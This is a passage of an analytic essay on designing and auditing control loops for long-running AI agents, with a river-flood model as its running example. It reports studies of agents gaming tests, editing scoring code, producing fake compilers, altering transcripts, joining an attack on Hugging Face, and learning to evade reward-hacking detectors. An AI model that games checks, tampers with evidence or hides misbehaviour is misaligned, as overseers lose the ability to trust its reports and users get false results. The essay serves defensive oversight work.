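This is one engineer's judgement of single builds, without repeated runs or independent graders. The comparison on the game program also doesn't isolate the evaluator's effect. The planner expanded the request into 16 features over ten sprints, so the harness attempted a much larger program than the single agent did. That larger plan accounts for some of the extra $191 and some of the improvement.

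### One check at the end, or several on the way

The move to a single check at the end fits the interval formula, in which the best interval doubles when the model becomes four times more reliable. For a two-hour build with 6-minute audits, the best interval is at least as long as the whole run once bad acceptances happen less than once in 20 hours of work.

Ro and colleagues found other evidence for checking at the end. They planted faults in more than 100 workflows and measured how much each fault damaged the final result. Faults in the last step did the most damage because no later step could repair them. Faults in the first step did the second most, because a misread instruction affects everything that follows. Later steps often corrected faults in the middle steps, except in those that combined results from many earlier steps. For the river model, the group might check the agent's understanding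 of the contract, the step that merges results from all forty basins, and the finished model.

More frequent checks brought only a small gain in *Let's Think in Two Steps* (2025), which tested agents that operate computers and websites. On OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks, the agent scored 21.7 without a verifier, 23.4 with a check at the end and 24.3 with a check every five steps. On web tasks, the scores were 45.0, 46.1 and 46.9, in the same order. These tasks are much shorter than an overnight run, so an early mistake has less time to affect later work. Differences of less than one point may also be due to chance.

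### When an audit pays for itself

An audit at the end of a run can be worth paying for even if it saves the agent no time, because it may keep a bad result from reaching people. Suppose one overnight run in ten ends in a false success, the auditor catches 70 percent of these, and each one it misses costs the hydrology group $500 in staff time. The audit then saves an average of 0.1 × 0.7 × $500 = $35 per run, so it is worth running if it costs less than that, counting the staff time spent on false alarms. If a new model produces false successes one-fifth as often, the saving falls to $7. Rajasekaran's observation about Opus 4.6 is an example of this effect.

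False alarms also become a bigger problem as the agent improves. A judge might catch 80 percent of bad results and wrongly flag 10 percent of good ones. When 30 percent of results are bad, 77 percent of its flags are correct, but when only 2 percent are bad, that falls to 14 percent, so most flags waste the time of whoever checks them.

*HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for tools that detect false citations, reaches a similar conclusion. Checks by language models cost about a hundred times as much as checks by fixed rules, and agentic versions cost another two to five times more without a proportionate gain. They were worthwhile where errors were common, or where a person reviewed the flags and removed the false alarms.

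### Cheap checks first

Some useful checks cost very little. Liu's completion certificates added about a quarter of a cent per run. In *VReAct*'s (2026) pilot study, simple programs that made no model calls produced eight of the nine corrections, although only on short tasks. A tiered audit runs a cheap check on everything and an expensive one only on what looks suspicious. The first tier could be a script or a fast text classifier like Advani's.

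Tiering can also shorten the checking interval. Suppose a 1-minute script checks the river model first and sends a quarter of checks on to the 6-minute audit. The average check then takes 2.5 minutes. If the script sends every bad candidate to the audit, the best interval falls from 60 to 39 minutes and the overhead from 20 to 13 percent.

The first tier lets some bad candidates through. Zhang, Yang and Xu (2026) measured this in *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, using recorded runs of agents doing office tasks, some of them harmful. Their first tier is a set of rules that flag risky actions, such as reading sensitive data and then sending something out, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 then audits only the flagged actions. Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) measured the savings on puzzles and mathematics in *When to Trust the Cheap Check*.

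| Test | Expensive checks, full auditing | Expensive checks, tiered | Result, full auditing | Result, tiered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office tasks (Zhang and colleagues) | 8.15 per run | 2.33 per run | 81.5% of unsafe runs detected | 72.8% detected |
| Sudoku (Kiyani and colleagues) | 5.32 per puzzle | 2.87 per puzzle | 44.2% solved | 43.1% solved |
| Hardest mathematics (Kiyani and colleagues) | 2.8 per problem | 2 per problem | 63.5% solved | 60% solved |

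On the office tasks, tiering reduced the number of tokens by 69 percent and halved the rate of false alarms, from 11.8 to 5.9 percent. It also detected a net seven fewer of the 81 unsafe runs, missing ten that full auditing caught. In five of those ten, the rules let the decisive action through. These actions included two mouse clicks recorded without the name of the button and a final report that no rule covered. Missing the final report matters for catching false success, because that is where the agent claims to have finished. In the other five runs, the model inspected the decisive action but judged it too mildly.

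The rules also needed tuning. Before a model revised them against known failures, the same system caught only 37.0 percent of unsafe runs and used 34,000 tokens per run. After the revision, it used 14,600 tokens per run and caught 95.0 percent of unsafe runs among those used for tuning, but only 72.8 percent on new tasks. An operator should therefore test a first tier on runs that were not used to design it.

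Kiyani and colleagues first run a check that uses few resources and returns a score between 0 and 1. Their system rejects answers with low scores, accepts those with high scores, and sends the rest to a second check that uses more resources. The more scores are clearly high or low, the less often the second check is needed. On Sudoku, most scores were, and use of the second check fell by 46 percent. On the hardest mathematics, many scores were in the middle, so the reduction was smaller and accuracy fell further.

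Other systems also save less when the work is hard. *AIVV* (2026), which screens data from autonomous systems for faults, passed about 5 percent of samples to its language models in normal operation but roughly half during a complex mission. A budget based on easy nights could therefore run out on a hard night, when the auditor is most useful. Reported savings also need to be read alongside the accuracy of the rules that produce them. *StepShield* (2026) calculates that tiering cuts monitoring costs by 74 percent because fixed rules settle 74.2 percent of an agent's steps. The rules were confident on those steps, but their verdicts may still be wrong.

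A loop can measure how often its first tier wrongly approves candidates by sending a random sample of the approved ones to the expensive auditor, as Kiyani and colleagues do in their method. Without these rechecks, the system has no way to tell whether the approvals were right, so it can't correct a threshold that has become too lenient. For the river model, the sample could expose an equation with a hidden table of corrections, which a script that only compares scores would always approve.

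Checking a smaller share of results saves computing time but delays any conclusion about the error rate. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) tested a method that checks a random share of a model's answers until it can certify that the error rate is below a set limit. Checking every answer gave the first certificate after about 70 answers. Checking a tenth of them cut the judge's computing time from 1.75 hours to about 10 minutes, but the first certificate took about 705 answers. The hydrology group may have only 200 cleared candidates in a week. If it audits 20 of them and finds nothing wrong, as many as 14 percent of the cleared candidates could still be bad, at 95 percent confidence.

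## Can the agent get around the loop?

An agent can get around the loop even without trying to. It keeps changing its work until something passes, so it tends to end up with the kinds of result that the auditor wrongly accepts. The auditor's error rate on a random sample of results may therefore understate how often it wrongly accepts the agent's work.

A loop can fail in four ways. In the overnight run on forty river basins, they might look like this:

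- The criteria don't match the goal. Every basin passes its test, but the model breaks down when snowmelt and heavy rain coincide.
- The evidence no longer reflects the world. The scores come from a test script that the agent has changed.
- The audit comes too late or not at all. The new model is already issuing flood warnings when the auditor finds the fault.
- Repeated attempts find a lenient verdict. The auditor refuses a result four times, then accepts it unchanged on the fifth.

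An agent can pass badly chosen tests, or resubmit work until an inconsistent judge accepts it, without intending to deceive. It may also corrupt the evidence or avoid the audit deliberately, but a careless edit or a crash has the same effect.

### Passing the tests without reaching the goal

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measured the mismatch between tests and goals on 30 programming tasks, from a small file parser to an operating system kernel. Each task had a written specification and visible tests that checked one feature at a time. Hidden tests checked whether the features worked together, as the specification required. The measure is

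gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed.

For example, on a task to build a database, one program passed all the visible tests but only 35 percent of the hidden ones. The agent had written separate code for each type of query, and the parts could not share the information needed for a combined query.

Large gaps were more common in longer programs. The 90th percentile of the gap, which one run in ten exceeds, rose by about 27 points with each tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution. The worst gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. Length explained only about a fifth of the variation.

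Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which means raising a score without achieving what the score is meant to measure. That label is too broad, because an agent that isn't trying to cheat can also produce a gap if it fails to make the features work together. In their own classification, deliberate exploits were rare, and features that didn't work together were much more common.

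In the most extreme exploit, a search loop had produced two C compilers.

| Candidate | Visible tests passed | Hidden tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine compiler | 53% | 43% |
| Fake that reproduced the expected answers | 97% | 0% |

The loop ranked candidates by their visible tests, so it dropped the real compiler and kept the fake one. Ranking them by the hidden tests would have reversed the choice.

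Neither giving agents more visible tests nor running longer searches reliably closed the gap. When the visible tests included combinations of features, the gap fell from 35 to 9 points on the database task but grew by 25 points on the compiler task. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but none reached zero, and developers have released newer models since the study.

Criteria can also fail when a model applies them. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an optimiser that raised its score by filling explanations with the judge's preferred vocabulary. The added text was meaningless but broke no rule. The judge had matched human labels on 80 percent of the 15 cases used to tune it, but on only 51.9 percent of the full set of 54. Like the rules in a tiered audit, a judge has to be tested on new cases, not the ones used to tune it, to find out how accurate it is.

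Instructions to the agent are a weak defence. *BAITBENCH* (2026) gave seven agents machine-learning tasks with optional shortcuts, and model judges classified 57 percent of the runs as reward hacking. Adding a validation rule to the prompt lowered the overall rate from 60 to 54 percent. The rate fell from 62 to 38 percent for GPT-5.4 but rose from 51 to 59 percent for a DeepSeek model.

### Why one judge caught the cheating

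A model judge detected cheating very well in one setting. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave coding agents 154 hard contest problems and ten minutes for each. The agents could see and edit most of the tests, which made cheating easy. The judge read the problem and the agent's final program. On problems with unambiguous tests, the GPT-5 judge raised one false alarm and had no known misses.

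The dataset had only 12 confirmed cases of cheating, and the published rates imply that about four of them came from unambiguous problems. A judge that misses half of such cases would still catch all four about 6 percent of the time. People also reviewed the programs that some method had flagged but only spot-checked the rest, so some misses may have gone unnoticed.

Still, the result is plausible because the judge could see the evidence. A contest program is short, and a program that contains answers to particular tests looks different from one that solves the problem. The result also fits Park and Choi's experiment, where the judge's wrong acceptances disappeared once the files contained everything needed for a verdict. The judges in Advani's customer-service study had a harder job because they had to infer from a conversation whether a database was in the correct state.

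Judges do worse when cheating is more varied. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) tested them on 517 transcripts covering 54 kinds of reward hacking. GPT-5.2 detected 45 percent of the cases when it saw one transcript at a time and 63 percent when it could compare several. Cheating that depended on the meaning of the task was harder to detect than cheating with a recognisable form in the code. A loop could therefore show the judge several candidates for the same task together, though the judge would have more to read.

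Hidden tests added little in EvilGenie, which seems to conflict with SpecBench. The results probably differ because the researchers chose their hidden tests differently. Gabor and colleagues held back a random sample of the original tests, so the hidden tests had the same weaknesses as the visible ones, and three flawed solutions passed both. SpecBench's hidden tests checked something different from the visible ones. For the river model, holding back a few ordinary weeks would catch memorised answers, but the group would need weeks with both snowmelt and heavy rain to test whether the model can handle both together.

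### When the evidence stops reflecting the world

A good test is useless if the agent can change the script that reports its result. *RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) used three machine-learning tasks to compare four levels of protection against a scripted attacker that tried both to change the scoring code and to read the test data during training.

| Protection | Changing the score | Reading test data |
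|---|---|---|
| None | Succeeded every time | Succeeded every time |
| Scoring code locked | Blocked | Succeeded every time |
| Test data blocked during training | Succeeded every time | Blocked |
| Both | Blocked | Blocked |

When the scoring code was locked, a clean copy outside the agent's workspace computed the official score. Each protection stopped one kind of interference but not the other, so a loop needs both.

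Atinafu and Cohen also ran ordinary agents, which they told only to improve the metric. These agents changed the scoring code in half the runs, and none tried to read the test data. With the scoring code locked, none of the changes affected the official score. Locking made the median run 25 to 31 percent longer, but only about 2 percent longer when the agent made no edits.

The 50 percent rate is a poor guide to current agents. The models, TinyLlama and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, are small and old, and the count includes any edit to the scoring code, even a clumsy one. The study also used two versions of the ordinary agent equally often, so a rate of exactly half could mean that one version always edited the scoring code and the other never did.

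In control runs where the agent changed nothing, the reported score differed from the official one in 7 of 120 runs with one model and 4 of 120 with the other. Atinafu and Cohen labelled these cases inconclusive. A control loop should also treat a mismatch as inconclusive and retest, without assuming that the agent tampered with the result.

How an operator counts suspected cheating can completely change the conclusion. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes in half its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR counted it as cheating when the model exploited faults in the test environment or used strategies the task prohibited.

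| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | About 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it considers none of the three figures robust. Discarding the suspicious runs left no data for several of the longer, most informative tasks. The river contract should therefore state in advance what happens to a flagged result, such as counting the basin as failed until a clean test has passed. METR also notes that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI reviewed and approved the post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

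According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 700 OpenAI agents under evaluation joined an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, seemingly to learn how their scorer worked. METR also found that agents had altered small parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts it examined. An auditor that relies on a transcript therefore needs a copy that the agent could not have changed.

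### Repeated attempts

An agent that tries often enough can get a lenient verdict by chance. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) found that the share of accepted programs that were wrong rose with the number of attempts. Early attempts solved the easy problems, leaving mostly hard ones, on which a wrong program was more likely to pass.

Suppose an agent solves 60 of 100 tasks on the first attempt and can't solve the other 40. If each wrong attempt has a 5 percent chance of passing the test, the first round accepts 60 correct results and an average of 2 wrong ones. After 20 rounds with the same agent and the same test, the loop has accepted the same 60 correct results and about 26 wrong ones, so about 30 percent of the accepted results are wrong.

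*NOVA* (2026), a theoretical paper, describes a similar problem in long searches. As real discoveries become rare, even a low error rate can fill the accepted results with false ones. If a share *p* of candidates are real improvements, and the auditor accepts a share *t* of these and a share *f* of the rest, the share of accepted candidates that are false is

(1 − *p*) × *f* / (*p* × *t* + (1 − *p*) × *f*).

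With *t* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.05, the result depends heavily on how many good candidates remain.

| Candidates that are real improvements | Accepted candidates that are false |
|---|---|
| 20% | 18% |
| 5% | 51% |
| 1% | 85% |

Results accepted after reopening a search that has run out of good ideas therefore deserve extra suspicion. The auditor could require a second test on fresh data for any gain found late in the run.

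Asking the same judge several times and taking a majority vote may not help. Voting reduces random errors, but it makes an error more frequent if the judge already makes it more than half the time. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) notes that voting can increase false acceptances by a larger factor than correct ones. For example, a judge might accept 95 percent of sound results and 60 percent of results with one particular fault. A majority of five votes raises these rates to 99.9 and 68 percent, which is a larger proportional increase for the faulty results.

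### Design answers and their price

Each of these failures has at least one design answer, but every answer costs something.

| Failure | Design answer | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria miss the goal | Hidden tests that differ in kind from the visible ones | Someone must write them, and they lose value as their results reach the agent |
| Criteria miss the goal | Referral to a person when the tests pass but the judge objects | Staff time, and the run may have to wait until morning |
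| Evidence is wrong | Scoring code and data that the agent can't write or reach | Setup work, longer runs and less information for debugging |
| Evidence is wrong | A read-only auditor | Any test that writes files needs a separate copy |
| Evidence is wrong | Append-only records | More storage, and mistakes need a correcting entry |
| Audit is late or missing | Final status held by the loop | A broken auditor delays finished work |
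| Repeated attempts pass | One verdict for each version of the evidence | A mistaken refusal stands until someone reviews it |

A read-only auditor, such as the one in LongHorizon-Harness, can't accidentally repair or damage what it inspects. If it could fix a broken result file, its verdict would describe the repaired file, and nobody would know that the agent had left it broken.

In an append-only log, the system can add entries but never change or delete old ones. Park and Choi recommend computing the current status from such a log, because an agent that can overwrite a status field can rewrite the run's history. If basin 12 passes at one o'clock and fails at three, the log keeps both results, whereas a single status field keeps only the latest. They base this advice on their experience with one deployment and did not test it separately. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) similarly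 records the events in a run that can affect its score, which should provide evidence that the run stayed within the limits of the evaluation.

Holding the final status in the loop is the main protection against a missing audit. Every run stays "not audited" until an audit succeeds, even if the agent's program exits early or the auditor crashes. However, if the loop depends on many audits, technical failures can often leave work unaudited. Suppose each of the forty basins needs its own audit, and each audit has an independent 1 percent chance of a technical failure. At least one audit will fail on 33 percent of nights. A single automatic retry of each failed audit lowers that to 0.4 percent.

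The new river model can't go live until it passes the audit, so the old model stays in use if the audit is overdue. This delays a real improvement, but the group would probably prefer that to a night of false warnings.

A person should review cases where the evidence conflicts or the contract is unclear. In EvilGenie, for example, some problems had tests that rejected valid answers. Even the human reviewers found it debatable whether an agent that worked around such a test had cheated, and a stricter judge or another test would not have settled the question.

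### Testing the isolation before a run

Before the agent starts, an operator can check that the protections work, as Park and Choi did with their secret string. A version of their test for the river model, with an added check on writing, could go as follows.

1. A trusted process reads a secret string stored with the hidden flood data. This shows that the string is there and the server is working.
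2. From the agent's environment, a script tries to read the string over the network and from the disk. Both attempts must fail.
3. The same script tries to change the scoring code, the log and the final status. These attempts must fail too.
4. The loop records the results and starts the agent only if every check has come out as expected.

Without the first step, a crashed server would look isolated. During the run, the loop can keep searching the agent's output and files for the string and stop if it appears.

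The test covers only the routes that someone thought to try. The search can also miss information that reaches the agent in another form, such as detailed feedback about the hidden data. The group should repeat the test whenever it changes the harness, the network or the agent's permissions. If several agents run at once, it should also test whether they can read each other's files. The checks take seconds to run but longer to design.

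### Training on the auditor's verdicts

A control loop does not change the agent's weights, but a developer could easily use the loop's verdicts as training data. If the developer rewards the agent whenever its work passes the audit, the agent learns whatever raises the pass rate. That includes doing better work, but also producing flawed work that the auditor passes by mistake.

This kind of training, called reinforcement learning, can encourage shortcuts. Zhao and colleagues cite a result from *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), in which reinforcement learning after the initial training was associated with a rise in the exploit rate from 0.6 to 13.9 percent.

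In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) tested whether a detector could prevent this. They trained the small model Qwen3-4B on three kinds of task where a shortcut earned extra reward, and penalised the model when a detector flagged the shortcut. They ran every setup ten times. On the coding task, a detector's accuracy before training poorly predicted how well it worked during training, because the model learned to produce answers that the detector misjudged.

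Simulated detectors with random errors did at least as well as real detectors of equal or higher accuracy. Random errors leave no pattern for the model to learn. With a simulated detector that was right 90 percent of the time, Wong and colleagues calculate an expected reward of 0.8 for taking the shortcut and about 1.25 for attempting the problem properly. An imperfect detector can therefore be enough if the model can't predict the detector's errors. Stronger penalties suppressed the shortcuts more, but they also increased the incentive to learn to evade the detector.

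Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, examined which of a judge's flaws a model exploits first when the judge is the only source of reward. Their prediction multiplies two rates:

exposure = how often the model makes the mistake × how often the judge accepts it.

If a judge accepts one kind of wrong answer 90 percent of the time but the model produces it only once in 1,000 attempts, its exposure, the product of the two rates, is 0.0009. Another kind that the judge accepts 30 percent of the time but that appears once in 100 attempts has an exposure of 0.003. The model should exploit the second kind first because it earns rewards more often. In the main experiment, the model exploited the flaw with the highest exposure first in all 12 runs where exploitation occurred, but the flaw that the judge accepted most often was first in only 6.

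The model exploited judges only on hard problems, where a wrongly accepted answer was often the only one in its group to earn a reward. A more accurate judge was not always safer. Of two related judges, the model exploited the more accurate one in all three runs on hard problems and the less accurate one in only one run. Lyu and colleagues had to train the mistakes into their small model beforehand because it rarely made them naturally, so the results don't show how often this happens in practice. The results do suggest testing an auditor on mistakes the agent actually makes, since a set of invented faults may miss the ones that matter.

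A developer that trains on audit verdicts needs a second auditor whose verdicts never influence training. If the pass rate rises with the first auditor but not with the second, the agent is probably learning the first auditor's habits. The drawback is that the developer has to run extra audits it can't train on. METR applies similar reasoning to GPT-5.6 Sol, whose misbehaviour was fairly easy to see. It is reassured that OpenAI did not train against the model's written reasoning, and warns that if future models show much less misbehaviour, they may have learned to hide it.
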